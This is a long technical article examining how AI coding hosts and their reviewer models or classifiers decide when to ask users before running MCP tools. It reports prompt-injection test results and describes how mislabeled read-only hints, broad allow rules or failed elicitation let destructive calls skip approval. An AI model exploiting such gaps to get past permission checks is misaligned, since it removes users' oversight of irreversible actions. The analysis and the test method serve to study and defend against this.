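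Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, which is the same distinction the OpenAI figures suggest. It still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After the change, the classifier's miss rate on all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%.

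When the classifier blocks a call, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic says that in a scripted run with nobody to ask, the blocked call doesn't run and Claude keeps working. If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the call.

Users can also influence the classifier through their messages. If a user writes "don't delete anything", the classifier should block `delete_project` until the user lifts the restriction. But the restriction can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message, so a deny rule is safer. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can delete things" wouldn't be enough, but naming the project might be.

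#### A comparison that used MCP tools

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test prompt injection in Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. The evaluator ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts (about 137) succeeded with full access and 5.83% (about 42) with Auto-review.

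The reviewer in Codex therefore stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test provides less evidence about Claude's classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even in `bypassPermissions` mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figure may be out of date.

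The agents controlled a browser through MCP tools, which makes this test more relevant to hints than OpenAI's own test. But Anthropic doesn't report which hints the tools had. In Codex's default approval mode, a browser tool marked read-only would have skipped Auto-review, so different hints could have produced a different success rate.

#### Auto mode in the Claude apps

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. In those sessions, an automated check reviews actions that the user previously had to approve. A call to `add_comment` may therefore run without the prompt one would expect from Anthropic's criteria for connector authors. The announcement doesn't specify how auto mode handles connector tools set to "Needs approval". Hartherz had reported in July that auto mode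 counted such tools as allowed.

### VS Code's Assisted permissions

Under "Assisted permissions" in a Copilot session, VS Code asks the user about any call that the reviewing model doesn't approve. The option isn't available in the Local harness, and companies can disable it.

A doubtful call goes straight to the user here, whereas Codex and Claude Code first let the main agent try another way. The user is more likely to be interrupted but makes the final decision on every call the model rejects. In a long unattended task, the agent would have to wait for an answer.

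Microsoft has published no approval rates or safety tests for this reviewer. It warns that the model can make mistakes and shows the warning again when a user first selects the option. Someone who opens a Codex session in VS Code can instead choose Auto-review, which follows OpenAI's rules.

### Whether the hints still matter

| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode | VS Code Assisted permissions |
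|---|---|---|---|
| Does a read-only label keep a call from the reviewer? | Usually | Probably not | Not documented |
| Does the reviewer receive the hints? | Yes, in code from March 2026 | Apparently not | Not documented |

#### Codex uses the hints twice

In Codex's default approval mode, Auto-review checks only the MCP calls that would otherwise prompt the user, so the hints determine which calls it reviews. If a server falsely marks `delete_project` as read-only and leaves out the destructive label, neither the user nor the reviewer gets a chance to stop the call.

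In the code of *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, a change OpenAI made to Codex in March 2026, the request the reviewer receives for an MCP call contains the server's name, the tool's name and description, the arguments, and the read-only, destructive and open-world hints. If the server didn't send a hint, Codex leaves it out rather than filling in the specification's default. The code doesn't show how much weight the reviewer gives to a hint compared with the arguments or the user's request.

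Users can make Codex's reviewer less dependent on tool hints by setting a server's approval mode to `prompt`. Every call to that server then needs approval, so with Auto-review on, every call should go to the reviewer, whatever the tool's hints. The user avoids most of the dialogs that `prompt` would otherwise cause, but the reviews require extra model calls. `writes` is a compromise that uses fewer model calls, because it sends `add_comment` to the reviewer but lets read-only tools run without review.

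#### Claude Code relies more on the call itself

Anthropic's current documentation doesn't specify whether a read-only label lets an MCP call skip the classifier, but its account of how it built auto mode suggests that the label doesn't. In that account, the tools that skip the classifier are on a fixed list of built-in tools that can't change anything, and calls to external tools go to the classifier. A call to `search_issues` would therefore go to the classifier despite its label, unless the user has an allow rule for it. Anthropic may have changed this since.

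The same account lists the user's messages and Claude's tool calls as the classifier's input, and the current documentation adds the project's instructions. Neither mentions hints, so the classifier probably doesn't receive them. If so, a server can't mislead it by mislabeling `delete_project`, and an accurate label can't help it judge a vaguely named tool such as `sync_data`. This description covers the checks that Claude Code requests itself. In many sessions Anthropic's servers now carry out the check, and Anthropic doesn't describe their input in the same detail.

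Anthropic also removes the results of earlier tool calls, so that text in a malicious issue or web page can't reach the classifier directly. Codex's reviewer does receive relevant results. It can see, for example, that a search found the project Codex is trying to delete, while Claude's classifier can't tell whether Claude found the project's name or made it up. The extra context could help Codex's reviewer decide better, but it also lets an attacker's text reach the reviewer.

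In auto mode, an allow rule can matter more than any hint, because Claude Code applies it before consulting the classifier. Claude Code suspends some broad allow rules when auto mode starts, including those that allow every shell command or every Python command, but Anthropic's list doesn't include rules for whole MCP servers. An existing allow rule for `mcp__tracker__*` would therefore let `delete_project` run without review, unless an ask or deny rule covers it.

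## When servers choose hints to control the prompt

If a host runs read-only tools without asking, a server's author can remove a prompt by changing one value in the tool's definition. The change often makes the label more accurate, as when Taylor labelled the dev.to tools or GitHub completed the hints on its own server. But in June 2026 the software company Glean began marking as read-only a tool that can create documents and send messages, because Glean's plugin already asked the user about those actions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for servers in their public directories would probably exclude such a tool.

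Some product documentation describes the hint to server authors as a permission. Workato's *Manage MCP server tools*, a guide for companies that build servers with Workato's software, explains the read-only setting as a way to "let an agent know it can run this tool without confirmation". An author who follows this wording might consider whether users should have to approve the tool instead of whether it changes anything, and could mark a tool that writes data as read-only.

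### Glean's `run_tool`

Glean connects a company's documents and applications to AI assistants. Its plugin for coding agents uses two general tools. `find_skills` looks up which actions are available to the user, and `run_tool` carries one out in Jira, Slack, Salesforce or another application. Searching Slack and creating a Google Doc are both calls to `run_tool`.

The plugin can ask the user to approve a write through elicitation, a protocol feature that lets a server request user input through the host. If the host also prompts before running `run_tool`, the user has to approve the same action twice.

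swarup-padhi-glean (2026), in *[Plugin] Mark run_tool read-only when HITL gates it*, removed the host's prompt by changing the hint. ("HITL" stands for "human in the loop", here Glean's approval step.) The plugin chooses the hint when the host requests the tool list:

| Glean's approval step | Host supports elicitation | Hint for `run_tool` | Who should ask about a write |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Yes | `readOnlyHint: true` | Glean |
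| On | No | None | The host |
| Off | Yes or no | None | The host |

The second row is a safeguard. The plugin skips its approval step if the host doesn't support elicitation, so a read-only label would then let writes run without approval. swarup-padhi-glean calls this "fail-open". Glean merged the change on 17 June 2026 as version 0.2.21 and kept it in a commit for version 0.2.22 the same day.

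A host cannot determine why Glean set the hint. The hint means that `run_tool` changes nothing, but Glean wants to convey that the plugin will ask the user about any changes. The protocol has no hint for that, and other hosts would ignore a field that Glean invented.

Glean's reason is understandable because its plugin can identify the action each call will perform, so it can prompt the user about the new document and let the Slack search run. A host that relies on the hints has one label for both actions, so it would prompt the user about the search too. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* also encourages authors to build a second approval step by stating that hints don't replace confirmation in the server. If an author follows that advice and labels a write tool accurately, users will often see two prompts.

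#### If the second approval fails

Once the host stops asking, the user depends entirely on Glean's step and loses a separate check run by software that Glean doesn't control.

Elicitation can fail even in a host that supports it. In *MCP elicitation does not render in the Cursor Agents window on macOS*, Arturo_Rodriguez reported that Cursor never displayed the form and that the tool call waited until it timed out. Cursor's staff reproduced the fault and found that the request didn't reach the right window when several were open. A check like Glean's would have passed, since Cursor does support elicitation. A July report, *MCP elicitation/create hangs Agent on Windows in Cursor 3.10.20*, describes the same symptom. Another user there still saw it in version 3.17.8, where the call ended as if someone had refused it.

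In these reports, the fault blocked work but didn't let an unapproved write through. That outcome depends on how the server handles a missing answer. If a server treated a missing answer as consent, the write would run, and a host that relied on the read-only label wouldn't have asked the user either.

Glean also lets each user turn off the second approval for an application, and advises companies to cover this option in their security policies. The two conditions for the read-only label don't include that setting, so a user who turned off Glean's confirmation for Jira, expecting the host to keep showing prompts, could get none from either Glean or the host.

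A safer way to avoid the double prompt is for the user to approve `run_tool` in the host, for example with an allow rule in Claude Code. This removes the same dialog but leaves the label accurate, and the user knows that the host will no longer show it. The drawback for Glean is that every user or company would have to set this up.

#### What the change does today

The `readOnlyHint` label probably has little effect on prompts now. According to Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools*, Cursor and Codex use their own approval prompts for the plugin, while Claude Code uses the plugin's approval step. Neither Cursor nor Claude Code has a documented rule that skips a prompt because of `readOnlyHint`. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user may therefore still see both Claude's own prompt and the plugin's, although the expected result in the June test plan was that Claude's prompt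 would disappear.

Codex acts on the hint, and in its default mode it would run `run_tool` without asking if the tool were labeled read-only. If Codex shows its own prompt, as Glean's documentation describes, it probably doesn't receive the label. Codex's setup connects it to Glean's configured MCP tools, so it may not use the code from June. In June, Glean also offered the plugin for Cowork, where the hint may have mattered more, but it no longer supports the plugin there.

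Glean's own confirmation step remains useful when the host rarely prompts the user. Glean still asks the user to confirm writes when Claude Code runs in auto mode or with permissions bypassed, unless the user has turned off confirmation for that application.

### One label for many actions

`run_tool` is an extreme case of a common design. Suppose the issue tracker had a single tool, `manage_issues`, with an `action` argument that could be "search", "comment" or "delete". Tidying the tracker might take 30 searches, five comments and one deletion. The table shows how many prompts the user would see if they hadn't saved any approvals.

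| Design | Host that asks unless a tool is read-only | Codex in its default mode |
|---|---|---|
| One tool, marked destructive | 36 | 36 |
| One tool, marked read-only | 0 | 0 |
| Three tools with accurate hints | 6 | 1 |

"Destructive" is the only accurate label for the single tool, because the hint has to cover the worst thing the tool can do. The user then has to notice the deletion among 35 similar dialogs. If the server labels the tool read-only instead, the deletion runs without a prompt.

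Saved approvals don't solve the problem, because in most hosts a user who saves an approval of `manage_issues` during a search also approves deletions. Splitting the tool lets users permanently allow searches and still get a prompt for deletions.

Server authors have reasons to combine tools anyway. michaellander's proposal for the website software Drupal, *Introduce support for Discovery, Planning and Execute calls for MCP and Agents*, describes a soft limit of around 40 tools. The host sends every definition with every request, and models make more mistakes as the list grows. The proposal would replace the individual tools with three general ones. Glean has the same problem on a larger scale, because its plugin covers more than 300 applications.

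gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, still recommends one tool per action and accepts a few more definitions as the price. For a server with hundreds of actions, a compromise would be two general tools. One would be marked read-only and refuse to perform writes, and the other would handle only writes. A host could then run Glean's searches without a prompt on the strength of an accurate label. Users would still see two dialogs for each write, but the split would remove the needless prompts for reads.

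*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes keeping the combined tool and making its hints depend on the call. Before running `manage_files`, for example, the host would send the server the intended arguments in a `tools/resolve` request. If the action is "read", the server would answer with `readOnlyHint: true`, and the host could skip the prompt. The fixed hints would still describe the worst case, for hosts that don't make the request. A reviewer asked what a host should do if the answer also changed the tool's input schema, which could make the arguments invalid.

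As gyorgy notes, the new hints would still come from the server, so a server that gives false information in its tool list could make these hints false too. The proposal became a draft in February 2026, but the Model Context Protocol specification of July 2026 doesn't include the new request.

### What the directories require

OpenAI and Anthropic both make hints a condition of listing a server, and both restrict tools that combine many actions.

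| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`, each set to true or false | `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: true`, whichever applies |
| Combined tools | A separate tool for each operation | Reads and writes in separate tools |
| Check before listing | Automated scans or manual review | Automatic scan |

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid authors from pairing a lookup tool with a generic tool that runs operations OpenAI hasn't seen individually. `find_skills` and `run_tool` work much like this. Anthropic rejects any connector tool that accepts both read and write web requests, even if its description explains which ones are safe. The author must provide at least one read-only tool and one write tool, and Anthropic prefers separate tools for creating, updating and deleting. These rules don't apply to the Glean plugin because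 Glean distributes it through Cursor's marketplace and its own repository.

OpenAI defines "destructive" more broadly than the specification does. Its definition includes messages and transactions that nobody can take back, so `send_email` would need `destructiveHint: true`. `purge_cache` could not keep both of its labels, because OpenAI wants `destructiveHint: false` on read-only tools. `sync_data` would fail because it has no hints. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a tool also needs the destructive label if it can do irreversible damage "even in only select modes", so `manage_issues` could not have a milder label.

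#### How the companies check the hints

OpenAI reads the hints directly from the server. In April 2026, it also required a written justification for each hint. The current guidelines no longer require one, but OpenAI still mentions justifications in its review requirements and warns that they can't override a hint. Describing a tool as "functionally read-only" doesn't help if the server sends `readOnlyHint: false`. An author who disagrees with the automated review can appeal.

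After publication, OpenAI periodically fetches the tool list again. If an author relabels `delete_project` as read-only, the old definition stays in use until the new one passes automated checks. The author therefore can't remove a prompt in ChatGPT just by changing the hint after approval.

Anthropic scans each submitted connector for policy compliance. Reviewers run a functional test of every tool only if the connector reaches the closer "Verified" review. A scan can find a missing hint, and perhaps one that conflicts with the tool's description, but it is less likely to catch a tool that quietly writes data.

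OpenAI's review seems to catch some labels that would wrongly suppress a prompt. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim describes a rejection because one or more hints didn't match the tools' behaviour. The developer suspected the cause was a tool that created a session on the company's server but had `readOnlyHint: true`, and planned to change the hint to false. Under the rule in ChatGPT's developer mode, that correction would add a prompt.

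The rejection didn't name the tool, though, and vague rejections can lead developers to guess. In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, ManuelDario couldn't tell which tool had caused a fifth rejection, so he set `openWorldHint: true` on all of them. In its default mode, Codex would then prompt the user for every tool with `readOnlyHint: false`, including tools that only add private notes. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a developer who had waited one to two weeks for each of four rejections asked OpenAI to identify the faulty hint.

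OpenAI's support also recommended `readOnlyHint: true` for a tool on ManuelDario's server that created or retrieved a checkout session, because no data changed. This advice is hard to reconcile with Hyunje_kim's belief that the rejection happened because their own tool created a session. The current guidelines favour `false` for tools that start stateful workflows, but a checkout link remains a borderline case.

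#### When the form rejected labelled tools

According to a reply to Hyunje_kim, OpenAI was trying to move such rejections into the submission form so that authors would see the problem sooner. The form itself caused problems that spring.

In April 2026, the developer in *MCP submission blocked* could not get past an error requiring every tool to set the three hints to true or false, even though the server did set them. OpenAI's scan had found every tool, and MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, reported no problem. The developer had found similar reports from February and March. Someone replied that the form "should be fixed now" but didn't explain the cause.

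*MCP submission still blocked* (2026) reported the same error on 23 May and asked OpenAI to investigate again. This time the developer found the mistake in the server's code, which had put the hints inside an extra level called `annotations`. The May report is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's April fix had failed.

A host that looked for the hints in the usual place would have treated those tools as unannotated and could have prompted the user even for reads, as with Taylor's server. The developer learned from the form that something was wrong. Private servers don't go through the form, so their authors might notice only the extra prompts.

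## The same seven tools in each host

The hosts that use hints seem to agree on four of the seven sample tools. They run `search_issues` and `fetch_page` without asking, and they ask before running `send_email` and `delete_project`. For `add_comment`, `sync_data` and `purge_cache`, either the hosts differ or their makers haven't published enough to tell. Most of the other hosts treat all seven tools alike.

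The table assumes the user is present, has saved no approvals and has no employer policy to follow. The letter after each outcome shows the evidence for it: D for the maker's documentation, C for public source code, U for users' reports and I for inference. "Model" means a second model decides, and a question mark means the outcome is not established.

| Host and setting | `search_issues` | `fetch_page` | `add_comment` | `send_email` | `delete_project` | `sync_data` | `purge_cache` |
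|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, "Allow low-risk actions" | Runs (D) | Runs (I) | ? | Asks (I) | Asks (I) | ? | ? |
| Codex, `auto` | Runs (C) | Runs (C) | Runs (C) | Asks (C) | Asks (C, D) | Asks (I) | Asks (C, D) |
| VS Code, Local harness | Runs (D) | Runs (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (I) | Runs (I) |
| VS Code, Copilot harness, "Manual permissions" | Runs (I) | Runs (I) | Asks (I) | Asks (I) | Asks (I) | Asks (I) | Runs (I) |
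| Claude apps without auto mode | Runs (I) | Runs (I) | Asks (I) | Asks (I) | Asks (D) | ? | ? |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Model (I) | Model (I) | Model (D) | Model (D) | Model (D) | Model (D) | Model (I) |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) |
| Cursor, Allowlist mode | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) |
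| Cline | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) | Asks (D) |
| Gemini CLI | Asks (I) | Asks (I) | Asks (I) | Asks (I) | Asks (I) | Asks (I) | Asks (I) |
| Antigravity | Asks (U) | Asks (U) | Asks (U) | Asks (U) | Asks (U) | Asks (U) | Asks (U) |
| Goose, autonomous mode | Runs (D) | Runs (D) | Runs (D) | Runs (D) | Runs (D) | Runs (D) | Runs (D) |

A server author can predict the prompts with confidence mainly in hosts where the hints make no difference. The evidence is weakest for the hosts where the hints matter most, which are the top five rows, from ChatGPT to the Claude apps. Documentation settles nine of the 35 cells in those rows, and Codex's code settles another four. The other 22 are inferred or unknown.

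The entry for ChatGPT and `delete_project` is based on the report about `delete_zone`, which predates the current permission levels. Antigravity's users reported on only a few tools and didn't mention hints, so extending their experience to all seven is an assumption. The row for the Claude apps doesn't cover auto mode, which is now probably the default for many subscribers.

No host is documented to refuse any of the seven tools by default, though ChatGPT may refuse actions it classifies as especially risky. In an unattended run, Gemini CLI and Claude Code in Manual mode refuse calls they would otherwise ask the user to approve, and Codex most likely does the same.

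### The tool without hints

Nearly every host with a known rule asks before running `sync_data`. VS Code's harnesses ask because they treat the missing `readOnlyHint` as false, while Cursor and Cline ask because the user hasn't listed the tool.

The server's author can prevent some prompts but not others, depending on why the host asks. Suppose `sync_data` only adds records to a private system, and its author accurately sets all three hints to `false`. Codex would then run it without asking, but VS Code would still ask because the tool isn't read-only. The hints would change nothing in Cursor or Cline, which would keep asking until the user added the tool to a list.

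Codex has changed the most of these hosts. OpenAI's *Adjust MCP tool approval handling for custom servers*, a code change from February 2026, extended the hint check to custom servers. Codex had previously checked hints only for apps linked through ChatGPT, so a custom server's `delete_project` tool ran without the hint-based prompt even when it was accurately labeled destructive. Codex apparently began asking about unannotated tools only later.

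For ChatGPT, the question mainly concerns custom servers, because OpenAI requires annotations on the tools in submitted plugins.

### The tool marked both read-only and destructive

VS Code probably runs `purge_cache` without asking, because it acts only on the read-only label, while Codex asks because it checks the destructive label first. The closest evidence for ChatGPT is OpenAI's statement to server authors that annotations help ChatGPT and Codex "choose appropriate confirmation and safety behavior". This suggests that the destructive label has some effect in ChatGPT, but not that it takes priority over the read-only label.

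The tool's author can avoid the question by correcting the labels. Deleting temporary files changes something, so `readOnlyHint: true` is wrong. The MCP specification counts the tool as destructive because it deletes data. OpenAI's definition covers outcomes that are irreversible or difficult to reverse, so it may not apply here, because a program can usually rebuild its temporary files.

If `purge_cache` has `readOnlyHint: false` and `openWorldHint: false`, Codex asks before running it when the author follows the specification, and runs it without asking when the author follows OpenAI's guidance. VS Code asks in both cases. Running the tool without asking seems reasonable for a cache, but an author who isn't sure that the files can be replaced should keep the destructive label.

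### The write that destroys nothing

Among the hosts that use hints, only Codex is known to run `add_comment` without asking the user. Declaring that the tool only adds data doesn't affect whether VS Code asks.

The tidying job involves 30 searches, five comments and one deletion. Without saved approvals, it causes 36 prompts each in Cursor and Claude Code's Manual mode, six in VS Code, one in Codex and none in Goose. If the user saves an approval the first time each host asks about a search or a comment, the count falls to three in Cursor and Claude Code and two in VS Code, and stays at one in Codex.

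Saved approvals therefore remove most of the difference in the number of prompts between hosts that read the hints and hosts that don't, at least for a long job with few tools. The hints prevent more prompts when a user connects many servers and calls each tool once or twice.

### What each host remembers

| Host | What it remembers | For how long | Can it include a destructive tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
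| ChatGPT, "Allow low-risk actions" | Low-risk actions through one connected account | Until the user changes it | Only if ChatGPT rates the action low-risk |
| ChatGPT, "Always allow" | Supported actions, apparently through one connected account | Until the user changes it | Yes, unless the action needs additional safety review |
| Codex, `auto` | One tool on one server | Session or permanently | Yes |
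| VS Code | One tool or a whole server | Session, workspace (some Local tools) or permanently | Yes, unless a setting makes the tool ineligible |
| Claude apps | One tool, a group or a whole connector | Until someone changes it | Yes |
| Claude Code | The tools a rule names | Later sessions in the same repository | Yes, unless the server demands a prompt every time |
| Cursor, Cline | Listed tools; in Cursor also whole servers | Until the user removes the entry | Yes |
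| Gemini CLI | The tools a rule matches | Current or future sessions | Yes |
| Goose | One tool | Until the user changes it | Yes |
| Antigravity | Not established for MCP tools | Not established | Not established |

No host is documented to withhold the "remember" option just because a tool has `destructiveHint: true`. Codex's code shows that it can offer the option for such tools. A test in the February change builds the dialog for a destructive tool on a custom server, with a warning that the tool "may modify or delete data", and checks that the dialog includes the option to remember the approval. A user who deletes one test project and picks that option approves every later deletion through the same tool in that session.

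The exceptions in the last column come from a VS Code setting, an extra field that Anthropic invented for Claude Code, and ChatGPT's safety review. The user or the server's author has to know about the first two and set them in advance.

Spendesk's *Chapter 3*, a guide for customers who connect the company's MCP server to Claude, says that in the default mode Claude Code asks the first time each tool is used and allows later calls for the rest of the session. Anthropic instead describes approvals that can last beyond the session. The guide may describe an older version. Spendesk also says that read-only MCP tools can run without confirmation in plan mode. That would mean `readOnlyHint` affects whether Claude Code asks the user, an effect Anthropic doesn't document.

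### Why behaviour and documentation differ

Most of the reported mismatches have one of four causes, and each has a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the host | ChatGPT for Android blocked a deletion that the web version handled normally | The host's maker |
| Documentation behind a product change | OpenAI's developer mode page still gives the 2025 approval rule | The host's maker |
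| A server that sent no usable hint | ChatGPT showed Taylor's read-only tools as write tools | The server's author |
| A different setting that takes precedence | Cursor ignored a user's own allowlist because the company managed MCP approvals | The user or an administrator |

Outdated documentation can be hard to recognise because nothing on the page looks wrong. For example, OpenAI's help article for administrators gives the current names of ChatGPT's permission levels, but an older copy of the article gives different ones, such as "Never ask". An administrator who finds the older copy will look for menu entries that have since been renamed.

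On Enterprise plans, Anthropic applies the stricter of the permission an owner sets for a connector and the one attached to a member's custom role. Some members may therefore still see prompts for a tool set to "Always allow". Owners aren't subject to those role limits, so an owner who tries the tool from their own account may not see what members see.

Some cases have several causes. The cancelled calls in headless Codex runs probably involved missing hints, a poorly documented change in Codex and a misleading error message. Adding hints to the server would have let read-only tools run, but the error message would still have been misleading.

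The reports are also a biased sample. Users notice unexpected prompts and complain about failed calls, but they are much less likely to notice a missing prompt, because the job still finishes. The small number of reports about unapproved calls is therefore weak evidence that such calls are rare.

### A test with a dummy server

A server that records every call can reveal missing prompts as well as extra ones. The harmless test tool in the Android thread was a similar check on a smaller scale. It failed in the same way as the real deletion, so the deletion code was probably not at fault.

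The full test needs all seven tools. In TypeScript, the core could look like this, with `server` created as usual and `descriptions` holding each tool's description:

```ts
const tools = {
  search_issues:  { readOnlyHint: true, openWorldHint: false },
  fetch_page:     { readOnlyHint: true, openWorldHint: true },
  add_comment:    { readOnlyHint: false, destructiveHint: false, openWorldHint: false },
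  send_email:     { readOnlyHint: false, destructiveHint: false, openWorldHint: true },
  delete_project: { readOnlyHint: false, destructiveHint: true, openWorldHint: false },
  sync_data:      undefined,
  purge_cache:    { readOnlyHint: true, destructiveHint: true },
};

for (const [name, annotations] of Object.entries(tools)) {
  server.registerTool(
    name,
    { description: descriptions[name], inputSchema: { text: z.string() }, annotations },
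    async ({ text }) => {
      appendFileSync("calls.log", `${new Date().toISOString()} ${name} ${text}\n`);
      return { content: [{ type: "text", text: "Done" }] };
    }
  );
}
```

The descriptions should match the sample tools, for example "Deletes a project and its issues". A description such as "test tool, does nothing" could change the result in any host where a model reads it. The Go development kit always sends a value for `readOnlyHint`, so it is unsuitable for `sync_data`. Before connecting a host, the tester should open the server in MCP Inspector and confirm that the hints arrive as intended.

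#### Preparing the host

A fresh profile means a new account or an empty configuration folder, with no saved approvals, project rules or other MCP servers. The tester should record the host's version, the subscription plan and the permission level shown on screen, because defaults differ by plan and change often.

- In Codex, the starting preset can depend on the folder. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends a read-only preset in folders without version control and may start in it until the user trusts the folder. The tester should also check that no granular approval policy is rejecting MCP prompts automatically, because every "asks" would then look like a refusal.
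- ChatGPT can't connect directly to a server on the tester's computer. OpenAI says it needs a remote server or a Secure MCP Tunnel, and custom servers can be connected only on the web.
- The Claude apps reach custom connectors from Anthropic's cloud, even when the user works in Claude Desktop, so the server has to be reachable from there.

#### Running the calls

1. **One call each.** Start a new session for every tool and ask for exactly one call by name, with a short harmless text. If a prompt appears, wait a few seconds, check the log, and then allow the call once.
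2. **A repeat after approval.** Choose a write tool that caused a prompt and save the approval as narrowly as the dialog permits. Call the tool again with a different text, then call `delete_project`. If no prompt appears for the deletion, and one did before, the saved approval covers more than the chosen tool.
3. **A repeat in a new session.** Close the host, reopen it and call the approved tool again.
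4. **A repeat after a changed hint.** With the approval still saved, set `destructiveHint: true` on the approved tool, have the host fetch the tool list again, and repeat the call.

`add_comment` suits the later steps in most hosts, but `send_email` is better in Codex, which should run `add_comment` without asking. To test whether a changed hint affects a session approval in Codex, the tester has to change the hint within the same session. Based on its February code, Codex should not prompt again, because the saved approval doesn't record the hints.

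The dialog and the log together show what happened to a call:

| Dialog | Log entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | The host ran the call without asking the user |
| Appears | Only after the user allows the call | The prompt works as intended |
| Appears | Before the user answers | The prompt doesn't control the call |
| None | None | The host refused or lost the call, or the model never requested it |

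In the last case, the host's record of the conversation may show whether the model requested the tool. A model can also use a built-in web tool instead of `fetch_page`, and the server logs nothing when this happens.

If no new prompt appears after a hint changes, the host may have ignored the new hint or never received it. Logging `tools/list` requests as well as tool calls helps show which happened. A ChatGPT workspace keeps its frozen copy of the tools until an administrator refreshes it, and VS Code's guidance for server authors warns that Copilot clients can refresh their tool lists differently. A host may also fetch the new list but keep using a stored copy, so the tester should repeat the call after reconnecting the server.

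#### Hosts that judge each call with a model

One call per tool is usually enough to test a fixed rule, such as the one in Codex's `auto` mode, because the same hints and settings should give the same result. This doesn't hold for Claude Code's auto mode, VS Code's "Assisted permissions" or Codex with Auto-review. It also doesn't hold for ChatGPT's default level if a model judges the context.

The test instruction affects such a model's decision. "Call `delete_project` once" is a clear request, so a reviewer has good reason to approve the call. In real work, the user's request may be much vaguer. A reviewer that reads the conversation, as OpenAI's does in Codex, can therefore approve a call in the test and refuse the same call in real work, or the reverse.

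Repeating a call gives a rough idea of how often the host intervenes, but only for that wording and those arguments. If *n* independent calls all run without a prompt, the highest rate of prompts still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 20 calls that is about 14%, and for 100 calls about 3%. To find out whether a hint affects the model's decisions, the tester would have to run many calls with the hint and many without it, keeping the description, arguments and conversation the same. A clear difference would show that the hint has an effect in that situation, but not how it affects decisions when the text contains a patient's name or the project is still in use. The result can also become outdated without an update on the tester's computer, because the maker may change a reviewer that runs on the maker's servers.
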